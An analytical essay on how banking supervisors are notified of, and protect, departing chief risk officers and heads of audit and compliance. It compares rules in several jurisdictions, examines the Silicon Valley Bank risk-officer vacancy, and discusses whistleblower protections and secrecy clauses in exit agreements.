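Luxembourg asks banks for much more documentation. The *Prudential Procedure for the Appointment of Members of the Management Body* (2022), issued by the CSSF, the country's financial supervisor, applies to the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit, among others. It defines a departure as a resignation, a dismissal, an agreed end to the contract or an internal transfer, so a bank cannot avoid the duty by calling the departure something else.

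If the officer resigns or agrees to leave, the bank must notify the supervisor "without undue delay". It must pass on all the reasons the officer gave, with a copy of the resignation letter or the termination agreement. If the bank dismisses or transfers the officer, it must inform the supervisor immediately and justify the decision in detail, including every argument that influenced the decision or that the bank put to the officer. The bank must also attach the prior decision or written agreement of its supervisory body, so that the supervisor can check that the board voted.

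The termination agreement may be the most useful of these documents. In the invented case of the CRO who opposed more property lending, the bank would call her departure a resignation in its letter. The agreement would show that the bank had paid her a year's salary and required her silence. An examiner who reads both has good reason to telephone her.

The bank must also state whether and when it intends to replace the officer. This requirement is sensible because Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. For the largest banks, the file goes to the European Central Bank's supervisory team.

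Even this procedure has gaps. The phrase "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline. The reasons for a resignation are those the officer "stated", which may be an explanation agreed with the bank. The CSSF also does not commit to speaking with the officer or anyone else.

### Ireland: directors who must report

Under the Central Bank of Ireland's *Corporate Governance Requirements for Credit Institutions 2015* (2015), a director with a material concern about the bank's governance must first raise it with the board. If the board has not dealt with it satisfactorily within five business days, the director must promptly report it to the central bank. Directors may also go to the central bank directly.

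Suppose the board approves the CRO's dismissal by six votes to five, and one of the five believes that the chief executive wanted to hide a loss estimate. If she considers this a material governance concern, she is obliged to report it. She was in the room and has no severance payment at stake, so her account may be better than the officer's. But she has to be willing to fall out with her colleagues, and she can excuse staying quiet by saying the concern wasn't material.

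If the bank becomes aware of a material deviation from the requirements, it must report this within five business days, with the background and a proposed remedy. The central bank can respond with sanctions or a prosecution, and can suspend or remove individuals from controlled posts.

The Central Bank of Ireland can also block a chief executive who tries to remove a CRO by merging her job with another, such as head of compliance. Its *Chief Risk Officer* (2015), the section of the same requirements that deals with the post, allows a bank to give the CRO's job to the holder of another senior control post only if the bank's business does not justify a dedicated CRO and the central bank approves beforehand. Banks in the highest impact category may not do it at all.

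### The UK and the US

In the UK, the CRO and the heads of internal audit and compliance are "senior managers", whom a regulator must approve individually. When one of them stops doing the job, the bank has seven business days to file a withdrawal form, Form C. The bank must warn the regulator as soon as practicable if the form will be "qualified". A form is qualified if the bank dismissed or suspended the manager, if the manager resigned while under investigation, or if other information casts doubt on the manager's fitness.

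Apart from dismissal and suspension, these triggers are designed to identify bad managers. A good CRO who resigns under pressure from a bad chief executive is not under investigation and her fitness is not in doubt, so the bank can send an ordinary form a week after she leaves.

Regulatory references add a second record. A bank that hires a senior manager must obtain references covering the past six years, and the former employer must disclose matters such as disciplinary action for breaches of the conduct rules. It may not sign an agreement that limits what it discloses. However, the reference describes the officer's conduct, so the next employer will not learn from it that the previous chief executive shortened her papers.

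In July 2025 the Treasury and the two financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, consulted on simplifying the regime. One proposal would cut the usual time for supplying a reference from six weeks to four. Another would relax the rule that lets a bank cover an unexpected absence for 12 weeks without getting the replacement approved. The bank would only have to apply for approval within the 12 weeks, and the replacement could stay until the regulator decided. Banks would be less rushed, but a chief executive could also work for longer with an acting CRO whom no regulator has vetted.

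The US has a stricter deadline for a small group of firms called swap data repositories, which store records of derivatives trades so that regulators can see who owes what to whom. A Commodity Futures Trading Commission rule, 17 CFR 49.22, requires a repository that removes its chief compliance officer to notify the Commission within two business days, but does not require it to explain the removal.

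| Regime | Event | Deadline | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Resignation or agreed exit | Without undue delay | The officer's stated reasons and the letter or agreement |
| Luxembourg | Dismissal or transfer | Immediately | Detailed justification and the supervisory body's decision |
| Bahrain | Resignation, suspension, dismissal or transfer | 5 working days | Notice; reasons under a separate rule for dismissals and suspensions |
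| UK | Manager stops performing the role | 7 business days, with earlier warning of a qualified form | Form C |
| US swap data repositories | Removal of the chief compliance officer | 2 business days | Notice of the removal |

The deadline for telling the supervisor depends on when the period starts as well as how many days it lasts. In Bahrain the period runs from the day the bank accepts the resignation. In the UK it runs from the day the manager stops doing the job, which may be weeks later.

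The differences between the deadlines are otherwise unimportant. If the hypothetical CRO resigned and left on Monday 1 June, the American deadline would fall on 3 June, the Bahraini one on 8 June and the British one on 10 June, counting Monday to Friday as working days. Her bank raised its lending limit in July, so under any of these rules the supervisor would have had about three weeks to ask why she left before the board voted on the loans she had opposed.

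### Vetting the successor

A supervisor who cannot stop a removal may still be able to reject the replacement. In Ireland, a bank needs the central bank's approval before it appoints a CRO or a head of compliance or internal audit, according to legalblog.ie's *Fitness & Probity*. The UK has the same requirement for senior managers.

Elsewhere in the EU, practice has varied. In Luxembourg, the CSSF required banks to notify it of a new head of a control function, but the appointment needed formal authorisation only if the person also belonged to the bank's authorised management. The EU's 2024 banking directive narrows these differences. Its new Article 91a requires banks to assess the suitability of people in key posts, and at larger banks the supervisor must also assess the heads of the control functions.

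This gives the supervisor an occasion to ask about the previous officer. An examiner can ask the new CRO whether he has read his predecessor's last paper on property lending, whether he agrees with her loss estimate, and what the chief executive told him about the job. If the candidate has never seen the paper, the examiner has learned something about the bank. The examiner can ask a candidate who thinks the estimate is too high to show his calculation.

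Vetting the successor may also alert the supervisor to a departure that fell outside every removal rule. The bank can call its CRO's exit a resignation, a retirement or a restructuring, but it still needs someone to run risk management, and the supervisor has to vet that person.

Vetting the replacement, though, protects the officer who left only indirectly and late. The supervisor judges the candidate's reputation, knowledge and experience. A well-qualified person who never argues with chief executives will pass, because that deference does not show up on a CV. A supervisor will also be reluctant to reject the candidate, because doing so leaves the bank without a permanent CRO for longer.

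### How a notice fails

The most common weakness is the agreed statement. The bank and the officer settle on a sentence such as "the parties concluded that the role required a different profile", and both repeat it to anyone who asks. The bank wants to avoid questions, and the officer wants the severance payment and a good reference. A supervisor who asks each of them for the reason will hear the same answer and may mistake this for confirmation.

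A bank and a departing risk officer can agree on a sentence explaining why she left much more easily than they can agree on what happened to every risk report over the past year. Examiners can therefore ask about events instead of reasons. They might ask the officer which of her recommendations the bank rejected in that year, and then request the related papers from the bank.

A bank can also present a forced departure as voluntary, which takes it outside Bahrain's present duty to discuss a dismissal. Luxembourg's broader definition covers such a departure, but the notice alone would not make the supervisor suspicious, because most resignations are voluntary and a notice of a forced one looks the same.

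In the third failure, the supervisor checks that the notice is complete but never calls the officer. None of the national rules in the table requires the supervisor to do anything with the information, although a bank can be punished for filing late. Outsiders cannot easily find out how often this happens, because correspondence between banks and supervisors is generally confidential.

A simple remedy would be to make the interview automatic, as Bahrain did, or to require the supervisor to record in writing why it decided against one. A supervisor could also publish how many notices it received each year and how many former officers it met, without naming anyone. The case for an automatic interview is strongest for resignations, because a forced resignation doesn't look like a dispute, as a dismissal does, and so gives the examiner no reason to call the officer.

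### Fairness to an officer who did the job badly

These rules can be hard on an officer whom the bank dismisses for ordinary incompetence. Imagine a head of internal audit who misses deadlines and quarrels with her staff. In most professions she would leave quietly and find a job that suited her better. Under a duty to give reasons, her employer sends a detailed account of her failings to an authority that may have to approve her next appointment. She may never see the account, and the bank has an incentive to make it harsh because it is also defending its own decision.

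She also has fewer rights than a bank director would in a similar position. In Luxembourg, if the authorities intend to refuse or withdraw a director's authorisation, they must tell the director the facts and legal grounds, hear the director's views and explain how to appeal. Under the procedure for reporting a departure, the officer has no comparable right to answer what the bank has written.

The supervisor is fairly discreet, so notifying it does not make the officer's appraisals public, and in the UK her next bank would have to ask for a reference anyway. A stronger reply to the objection is that it supports interviewing the officer. If the bank is going to give the supervisor its version of her departure, she is better off with a chance to give hers. This is true even of a poor performer, who may be able to show that the bank had halved her staff before it complained about missed deadlines.

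The bank should also have to send the officer a copy of the reasons it gives the supervisor. Guidance on British regulatory references already takes a similar approach, since fairness will normally require an employer to let the person comment on an allegation before it goes into the reference. Luxembourg's requirement that the bank list the arguments it put to the officer is similarly useful. If the bank told the officer that she was slow but told the supervisor that she was dishonest, the supervisor can investigate the discrepancy.

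One bank that replied to the Bahraini consultation feared that an employee in a control function could misuse the protection. A weak CRO who expects to be dismissed might write an alarming memo and later claim that the bank punished her for it. The supervisor can test such a claim by checking when she first raised the risk, whether her figures are accurate, and when the bank first recorded doubts about her work. This takes time, and the bank may remain under suspicion until the supervisor finishes. But where the supervisor has no power to object to her removal, the bank does not have to keep her in the meantime.

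## Public disclosure of departures

If a bank publicly announces that its CRO has left, rather than telling only its supervisor, shareholders can ask why on the next results call, bondholders can ask for a higher interest rate, and a company with uninsured deposits can move some of them elsewhere. An announcement also puts pressure on the supervisor, because a legislator who reads that a large bank has no CRO may ask what the supervisor is doing about it.

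Journalists routinely look for such news. *Business Beats Basics* (2024), a guide for business reporters, teaches them to search for Form 8-K, the report in which a listed US company announces important events between its regular financial reports. A reporter can pull up the newest filings from every company at once, and many have contracts or letters attached.

The Basel Committee wants banks to disclose a CRO's removal publicly. US securities law has detailed rules on announcing departures, but they require public disclosure for only some CROs and rarely for a head of internal audit.

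### Which departures a US company must announce

Item 5.02 of Form 8-K requires a company to report within four business days if its president or its principal executive, financial, accounting or operating officer leaves. It does not list the CRO or the head of internal audit.

Either could still qualify through pay. Posner's *Reminder*, a note on an earlier revision of the form, explains that Item 5.02 now also covers every "named executive officer". These are the people whose pay a company must publish in detail each year, mainly the chief executive, the finance chief and the three best-paid other executive officers. Suppose a bank pays its heads of lending, trading and technology $3 million each and its CRO $2 million. The bank has to tell the market within four business days if the head of technology resigns, but it doesn't have to file anything if the CRO resigns.

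The company's latest annual pay disclosure determines who is on the list, according to an answer, reproduced by PwC, from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A CRO whose pay rises into the top group in January is not covered until the company publishes its next pay tables, usually in spring. Heads of internal audit rarely qualify, because they are seldom paid enough and often are not executive officers.

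The SEC (2017) treats changes in directors and principal officers as events at the level of the listed company, so the departure of a subsidiary bank's CRO may not require disclosure. A bank without publicly traded securities generally files no Form 8-K.

Even when the rule applies, the company need not give a reason for the departure. It must disclose the fact and date of the departure and describe any important pay arrangement that goes with it. Audit Analytics' *CEO and CFO Departures*, a study of filings from 2016 to 2018, found that companies varied greatly in how much information they gave about departing executives.

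### Why an auditor can answer in public and a CRO cannot

The SEC requires much more disclosure when a company changes its outside auditor, the accounting firm that checks its published accounts. Under Item 4.01 of the same form, the company must state whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it, and whether the board or audit committee approved the change. It must also report any serious disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during the last two financial years and the months since, even if the two sides later settled it.

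The company must then show the auditor what it has written and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees. The company must file that letter publicly, normally within ten business days of its report. Suppose a finance chief wanted to count $40 million of sales a year early, the auditor refused, and the company changed auditors. If the company reports that there were no disagreements, the old auditor can publicly contradict it about two weeks later.

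If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, Item 5.02 of Form 8-K requires the company to describe the disagreement. The director may supply a letter correcting that description, and the company must file it.

| Who leaves | What the company must announce | Public reply |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | The change and any serious disagreements | Yes, a letter to the SEC |
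| Director who resigns over a disagreement | The departure and the disagreement | Yes, a letter to the company |
| Named executive officer | The departure, its date and important pay arrangements | No |
| CRO or head of internal audit outside that group | Nothing under Item 5.02 | No |

The SEC requires no equivalent letter when a CRO leaves, probably because investors rely on an auditor's opinion and so have an interest in learning that the auditor and the company disagreed. A CRO's reports go to the board, and outsiders never see them. The auditor is also a separate firm with other clients, so it can contradict the company more easily than a CRO, who needs a reference and may have signed a secrecy clause.

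At a bank, a dispute between a CRO and the chief executive often concerns something that examiners have found, and US banks generally may not publish confidential supervisory information without the regulator's permission. A candid letter from a CRO could therefore break the law. But the director's letter shows that the SEC is willing to publish an insider's side of a dispute. The SEC could give CROs a similar right that excludes confidential findings, which they could still discuss with the supervisor.

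### The vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank

An important vacancy can stay out of public view for a long time, as one did at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). SVB lent mainly to technology and life sciences companies and took most of its deposits from them. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when the bank failed on 10 March 2023.

Laura Izurieta joined SVB in 2016 after 16 years at the US bank Capital One, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). In late 2021 a new and larger team of Federal Reserve supervisors began to find that SVB's risk management had not kept pace with its growth. In February 2022, more than two months before Izurieta left her post, the chief executive, Greg Becker, indicated to the supervisors that he intended to replace her as chief risk officer, according to *Supervision of SVBFG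 by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review.

SVB's shareholders held their annual meeting on 21 April 2022 (SVB Financial Group, *Notice of 2022 Annual Meeting of Stockholders*, 2022). Izurieta stopped serving as CRO eight days later, on 29 April. She stayed on in a non-executive role, helping with the transition and the search for a successor, and left the company on 1 October. Her successor, Kim Olson, took over on 27 December, so the post was vacant for almost eight months (242 days).

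In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers ran the department. Many of them were new, and in August the supervisors observed that they were "still completing baseline assessments". On 31 May the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and its Californian counterpart had sent SVB's board a letter marked "restricted", with three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit that required immediate attention. In August they cut SVB's governance rating to "Deficient-1", according to another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review.

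The supervisors could also have cited SVB for violating the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, which requires a CRO with suitable experience. They considered it, consulted staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, and decided against it because SVB was looking for a replacement. The review later gave this as an example of supervisors treating progress as good news when the bank was still below the required standard.

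The public learned that SVB had hired a new CRO before it learned that the post had been vacant. On 4 January 2023, SVB (2023) announced that it had hired Olson to help build its risk management "through our next phase of growth", without mentioning Izurieta or the eight months without a CRO. The parent company, SVB Financial Group (2023), first disclosed the vacancy on 3 March in its preliminary proxy statement, which tells shareholders what they will vote on and how much the executives earn. This was 308 days after Izurieta left the role and a week before the bank failed.

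If Item 5.02 had applied to Izurieta, SVB would have had to announce her departure by early May 2022. It apparently did not apply, because she was not a named executive officer for 2020 or 2021. She became one for 2022, probably because of the cost of her departure. SVB paid her $450,000 in place of a bonus, $1.5 million for five months of transition work and $457,192 in severance, plus some benefits. With nine months' salary, the total was about $2.9 million, slightly more than the general counsel earned that year. If she had received only her salary, SVB would probably not have had to include her in the pay tables, and the public might have learned even less about her departure.

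The same proxy statement listed hiring a new CRO among SVB's achievements for 2022 and among the reasons for Becker's $1.5 million bonus. It stated that SVB had started the discussions with Izurieta and that the separation was "without cause", but did not explain why SVB wanted a change. Around the day SVB failed, Fortune (2023) asked it about the vacancy and got no reply. By 15 March the Federal Reserve was looking into the vacancy, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023).

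In April 2023, after the bank had failed, the finance chief and then Becker resigned from its parent company. SVB Financial Group (2023) reported both resignations under Item 5.02. The same rule had not required an announcement when the bank lost its CRO, although it had more than $200 billion in assets at the time.

### What the review concluded about the vacancy

SVB disclosed Izurieta's departure late, but the Federal Reserve did not find that the bank removed her for giving unwelcome warnings. According to the Federal Reserve, the CRO, the board and management had all failed to see that a year-long programme to improve risk management wasn't working, and both SVB and its supervisors concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of that size.

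The review also did not find that the vacancy caused the failure. It stated that an empty CRO post "removes one layer of important internal oversight", but that the businesses, finance and treasury were responsible for managing risk. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* attributes the failure to the board and management, supervisors who were slow to see and fix the problems, and weaker regulation. SVB did make some of its worst decisions during the vacancy. In July 2022, for example, it removed the last of the hedges that protected its income against rising interest rates. But it had been breaching its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, while Izurieta was at the bank, so having a CRO might not have stopped it.

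These conclusions rest on limited evidence about the departure itself. Federal Reserve staff wrote the review in under seven weeks. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) describes interviews with Federal Reserve staff but mentions none with Izurieta or anyone else at SVB. The Federal Reserve also had a stake in the conclusions, since its supervisors had agreed that she should be replaced and had tolerated the gap.

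A new inquiry may add to this. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first review as rushed and limited in scope. Bowman (2026) announced the new inquiry's first results in September 2026, in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. They blame a "culture of risk aversion" and diffuse decision-making among supervisory staff, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. That fits the decision not to cite the vacancy. But the preliminary report only assesses three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026) in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, so it gives no new account of why Izurieta left.

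The supervisors already knew about the plan to replace the CRO and about the vacancy, and they knew that many of the officers filling in were new, so better private notice would have told them little. A public announcement in May 2022 would have let investors ask who was running risk management, and why the Federal Reserve was allowing the post to stay empty, ten months before the failure instead of one week. We can only guess whether those questions would have changed anything.

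### Defamation, stock phrases and bank runs

A bank that announces it dismissed its CRO for poor judgment may face a defamation claim, and in a small profession the announcement could end her career even if she wins. The bank can avoid most of this danger by publishing facts instead of opinions, because it can prove such facts from its own files and truth is a defence to defamation. SVB's proxy statement, for example, disclosed who started the discussions, when Izurieta left the role and what she received, without criticising her work. A bank should also show the officer the text beforehand, as it must show an auditor its statement under Item 4.01.

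Lawyers' caution creates the opposite problem, announcements that explain little about why an officer left. A company can write that the officer left "to pursue other interests", and an officer who has signed an exit agreement may confirm it. It would help to require the bank to state whether it or the officer first proposed the departure, whether the board voted, who is doing the job now and when the bank expects to fill the post permanently. A false answer in a securities filing can bring penalties. Even a vague announcement, if it is prompt, tells readers that the post has changed hands or is vacant, which SVB's investors did not know for ten months.

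The danger of a run is more serious. SVB lost over $40 billion of deposits on 9 March 2023 and expected to lose more than $100 billion the next day, whereas Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. If a bank announced that its CRO had left after warning that it was short of cash, depositors might withdraw their money before anybody could check whether the warning was correct, which can cause even a sound bank to fail.

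This is a good reason to keep the details of a dispute confidential to the bank, the officer and the supervisor, as the Basel rule does, but a weaker reason to hide the departure itself. If every large bank had to announce every change of CRO, most announcements would concern retirements and new jobs, so one more would give depositors little cause to panic. They have more cause when they discover an old vacancy at a bank already in trouble. SVB disclosed the news about its CRO five days before it announced a $1.8 billion loss, although the Federal Reserve did not list that news among the likely triggers of the run.

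A rule could also allow a short delay for a bank in real difficulty. Form 8-K already lets companies postpone reporting some new appointments, as WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) sets out. For a CRO's departure, the supervisor could approve the delay, but the rule should cap it at a few weeks because the supervisor may have its own reasons to avoid publicity, especially if it has long known about the vacancy and done nothing.

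## Private access to supervisors

Private access lets a CRO or head of internal audit tell the supervisor about a dispute before anyone has proposed a removal, whereas notices and public announcements come when the officer is already leaving.

Access can take three forms. The supervisor may hold regular meetings with the officer, whether or not anything is wrong. The officer may have a right to contact the supervisor when she needs to, though the chief executive may see this as a betrayal. Or she may have a duty to report, which lets her say that she was required to report, but exposes her to a penalty if she stays silent.

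### Regular meetings

Suppose the CRO who opposed the extra property lending has never spoken to an examiner alone. In February she calls one about her edited paper, and two weeks later the examiner asks the bank for every draft of it. Only a few people know there was more than one draft, so the chief executive can guess who called.

Now suppose the CRO has had a scheduled meeting with the same examiner every quarter since she took the job. The February meeting has been in her diary for months, so the chief executive can infer nothing from it. The examiner can further hide that she was the source by asking for all the papers sent to the risk committee since the summer, including drafts. After two years of meetings, the examiner also knows whether she is easily alarmed, and will notice if the chief executive cancels a meeting or insists on sending a colleague with her.

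The Basel Committee recommends such meetings in its guidelines on internal audit. Under Principle 16, supervisors should communicate regularly with a bank's internal auditors to discuss the risks each side has found, understand what the bank is doing about them and monitor how it responds to known weaknesses. Under paragraphs 10.68 to 10.74, the supervisor should first learn how the audit function works and where it stands within the bank. The two sides then meet periodically to review the auditors' risk analysis, findings, recommendations and audit plan. The supervisor may also ask for audit reports and share information that would help the auditors do their work.

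The supervisor is meant to start this relationship, which should be "structured and transparent", so the bank knows that the meetings take place. That helps a nervous head of audit, because nobody can accuse her of asking for the meetings. But these paragraphs give her no right to insist on one if the supervisor never calls it.

Supervisors decide "on a case by case basis" whether senior management attends. This is better than letting the bank decide, but it brings back some of the suspicion that routine meetings prevent. If executives sit in on three meetings and the examiner excludes them from the fourth, they will wonder what the auditor has been saying. A private half-hour at every meeting would avoid this.

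Some banks already give their head of internal audit a private session with the board's audit committee at the end of each meeting. In its *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024), the European Central Bank (ECB) lists this among the good practices it has seen. Elderson (2026), in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, announced that the ECB would replace the draft with a report on good practices in early 2027, instead of a formal guide, and that banks may comply with the law without following any of these practices.

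The Basel Committee gives less detail for CROs and heads of compliance. Its governance guidelines call for supervisors to interact regularly with the people responsible for all three control functions, through scheduled meetings and ad hoc calls and e-mails, and more often at systemically important banks. The topics include pay as well as "management issues and succession planning", so an examiner could naturally ask a CRO whether anyone is planning to replace her. But the relevant paragraphs do not address whether executives should be present.

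### Practice in the euro area and the United States

The ECB supervises the euro area's largest banks through joint teams of its own staff and national supervisors. Each team draws up a yearly schedule of meetings with its bank. According to the ECB's *Supervisory Manual* (2024), the team typically meets the CRO and the head of internal audit at least once a year, as it does the chief executive, the finance chief and the chair of the supervisory board. Meetings with the head of compliance are optional.

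One meeting a year is weak protection. If the CRO sees the supervisory team in November and her dispute begins in January, the chief executive has ten months to remove her before the next scheduled meeting. The supervisor or the bank can ask for an extra meeting, but the manual does not give the CRO that right herself, and the chief executive may claim to speak for the bank. The manual also does not specify that the annual meeting is private.

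In January 2013, the US Federal Reserve issued *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing; Supplemental Policy Statement* as letter SR 13-1, for institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. Under the statement, the audit committee should meet the head of internal audit without senior managers present "as needed", but there is no equivalent provision for private meetings with examiners.

Examiners have regular reasons to talk to the head of audit. They should review the independence and quality of internal audit at least once a year, and they tell the head of audit directly whether they consider the function effective. If they do, they may rely on its work and do less testing of their own, but they stop relying on it if they judge it ineffective. A chief executive who replaces a strong head of audit with a weak one may therefore bring more examiners into the bank, which is a modest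 deterrent. Examiners can speak privately with the head of audit during the annual review, but the head of audit depends on them to think of it.

### The right to call and the duty to report

Any officer can call the supervisor, but a right to do so means that the bank may not forbid the call or punish her for it. The value of the right therefore depends on the laws against retaliation. It is useful in emergencies that can't wait weeks for the next scheduled meeting, such as an order to delete a loss estimate the day before an inspection.

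UK conduct rules go further and require senior managers such as the CRO to disclose information that the regulators would reasonably expect to receive, even if nobody has asked for it. A CRO who reports that the bank is hiding losses can truthfully tell the chief executive that staying silent could have ended her own career, which may ease the conflict between them.

The duty to report concerns to the regulator has no clear threshold. A chief risk officer probably need not report a lending limit she thinks is a tenth too high, but she surely must report if she thinks the bank could fail. Between those cases she has to guess, and if the loans go bad, the regulator will judge her guess with hindsight. She may therefore report everything, which makes the serious warnings harder to notice.

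The Basel Committee also expects the head of internal audit to tell the board about any significant disagreement between the risk function and senior management over the level of risk, if the risk function has not done so. In the invented case, the head of audit should have told the directors about the loss estimate that the chief executive's office had moved to an appendix. The information would still have gone only to the board, but the chief executive would have had to silence two officers instead of one to keep it from the directors.

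### Laws that protect the conversation

The main American protection is section 1831j of title 12 of the US Code, *Depository institution employee protection remedy*. It forbids insured banks from dismissing employees, or discriminating against them in pay or conditions, for giving information to a federal banking agency or the Attorney General. The information must concern a possible breach of the law, gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority, or a serious threat to public health or safety.

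Unlike the European rules on board approval, the section covers a cut in the officer's bonus or a change in her employment conditions as well as a dismissal. She has two years to sue, and a court can order the bank to reinstate her and pay damages. The burden of proof comes from the law on federal employees. She must show that her report contributed to the bank's decision, and the bank must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. An officer loses the protection if she deliberately took part in the violation, or if she knowingly or recklessly gave the agency substantially false information.

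The section names insured banks but not the holding companies that own them, so a CRO employed by a holding company may fall outside it. It also doesn't protect a CRO who warns only the board, because the information must reach an agency or the Attorney General. Regular meetings with supervisors help here too, because a CRO who raises a possible violation at one has already provided the information. She should keep a dated note of what she said.

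In the EU, Article 71 of the capital requirements directive requires member states to ensure that supervisors have effective procedures for receiving reports of breaches of banking rules. These procedures must protect bank employees who report from retaliation and keep their identity confidential unless national law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case. Banks must also provide an independent internal channel. The European Banking Authority's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) accordingly has separate sections on internal alerts and on reporting breaches to the authorities. Under the EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019, once an employee shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must justify what it did.

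| Law | Who receives the information | What it must concern | Main gap for a CRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 1831j | Federal banking agencies or the Attorney General | Possible violations, gross mismanagement and similar abuses | Names insured banks, not holding companies |
| EU, Article 71 | Bank supervisors | Actual or potential breaches of banking rules | Dangerous but lawful decisions |
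| US, SEC Rule 21F-17 | The SEC | Possible violations of securities law | Conversations with bank supervisors |

These laws cover fraud more clearly than bad judgment. The hypothetical CRO's bank wanted to lend another £3 billion against commercial property, which is legal. A court might consider the editing of her paper gross mismanagement or an abuse of authority, but she could not rely on that. Regular meetings with supervisors don't have this limit, because an examiner can discuss any risk that interests them.

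### An auditor who went to the supervisor

The case of Matthew Erhart shows how slowly the law can work. Erhart was an internal auditor, not the head of the function, at BofI Federal Bank, a Californian bank now called Axos. In early 2015 OCC examiners were carrying out a full examination of the bank, and Erhart believed it was withholding information from them. His supervisor, the OCC's contact for audit matters, had promised to take Erhart's concerns to the board's audit committee but instead walked out of the job on 5 March.

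Erhart contacted the OCC the next morning and spent much of the weekend writing up his concerns in a 10- to 15-page document. The bank was trying to dismiss him around the same time, according to *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2023), in which the US District Court for the Southern District of California upheld the jury's verdict. The bank had opened locked cabinets at his workstation and found a memo about suspected wrongdoing involving the chief executive. It dismissed him that June for failing to return to work after a medical leave.

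The bank countered that Erhart was wrong about the alleged misconduct, had strayed outside his job and wanted to bring down the bank, and that his supervisor had left because of burnout and back pain. In 2022 a jury awarded Erhart $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 for defamation over the chief executive's disparaging remarks about him on a call with investors. A federal appeals court upheld the award in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofI Fails to Overturn $1.5 Million to Whistleblowing Auditor* (2025).

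Erhart won almost ten years after he called the OCC. The award included nothing for lost wages, because he had not supplied an estimate in time. The court ordered the bank to pay $2.4 million for his lawyers' fees, which was more than his damages, according to Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict*. The retaliation claims that reached the jury rested on Californian law and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, so the verdict does not test section 1831j. Still, it would offer little reassurance to a CRO deciding whether to call an examiner.

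The case also shows the risk of relying on one person for contact with the regulator. When Erhart's supervisor left in the middle of an examination, the audit department lost its contact with the OCC, and Erhart, who was about 28, had to re-establish it alone. Examiners could reduce this risk by occasionally meeting the head of audit's deputies.

### Secrecy clauses in exit agreements

BofI sued Erhart in turn, accusing him of breaking his confidentiality agreement. *Erhart v BofI* (2017) records that the bank had treated its correspondence with regulators, its lawyers' communications and its audit findings as confidential. The court ruled that the agreement did not apply to communications with the government, and that an employee may be able to take some documents to support the allegations, according to Proskauer's *California Federal Court Permits Former Bank Internal Auditor's Whistleblower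 Claims to Proceed*. The law firm Littler reported that the court was much less receptive to the argument that the law protected his alleged leaks to the *New York Times*. The jury later rejected all six of the bank's claims.

An officer who leaves under a settlement usually promises confidentiality in return for money. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can penalize a company for the wording of an agreement even if the company never tried to enforce it.

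In September 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw agreed to pay $10 million over agreements that, among other things, required departing employees who wanted to collect deferred pay to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Such a requirement gives a risk officer with a large deferred bonus a strong reason not to contact the authorities until the money arrives, and by then the evidence may be old.

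Penalties can be far smaller. The retailer Foot Locker settled for $148,000 in May 2026, according to PLI's *A Continuing Enforcement Priority?* (2026). About 148 departing employees, including senior executives and finance staff, had signed agreements that purported to waive their right to a whistleblower award, so the penalty was roughly $1,000 per agreement. The case matters mostly as a signal. It was the first of its kind under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, according to the law blog Regulatory Oversight. The largest penalty against a bank, $18 million from JPMorgan, concerned agreements with customers, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan broke whistleblower protection rule, SEC alleges*.

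Rule 21F-17 protects contact only with the SEC. A former CRO who wants to speak to the OCC, but whose agreement forbids her to discuss the bank with "any third party", would have to rely on section 1831j and on a court refusing to enforce the clause. British law is simpler because the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a clause to the extent that it would prevent a protected whistleblowing disclosure. But a void clause can still frighten an officer who has not had a lawyer read it. An interview after departure is of little use if the officer believes she will lose a year's pay by attending, so regulators could require every exit agreement to state plainly that she may speak to the supervisor without notifying the bank or losing any money.

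### Rewards, and the limits for audit and compliance staff

The SEC also pays people who report violations. If their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, they can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. A $20 million penalty would bring an award of $2 million to $6 million, enough to replace several years of a CRO's salary.

If a person's main duties are compliance or internal audit, the SEC generally does not count what they learn through that work as independent knowledge, so they cannot earn an award for reporting it. The bank already pays them to find violations and raise them internally, and the SEC did not want them to save up their findings for a reward. A CRO may not belong to this group, but a similar limit covers officers who learn of a violation from someone else or through the company's procedures for detecting violations.

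There are three exceptions. The employee can qualify for an award if she reasonably believes that reporting is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or investors, if she reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since she told the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or her own supervisor. For example, if a head of internal audit tells the audit committee about a fraud on 1 March, then from 29 June she can report it for an award. In 2014 the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties who had reported internally and then waited 120 days while the company did nothing.

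The limits affect only the award. A head of audit may call the SEC on the first day, and Rule 21F-17 protects that call too. But if she expects to be dismissed, she may feel that she needs the award, and 120 days is long enough for a chief executive to remove her.

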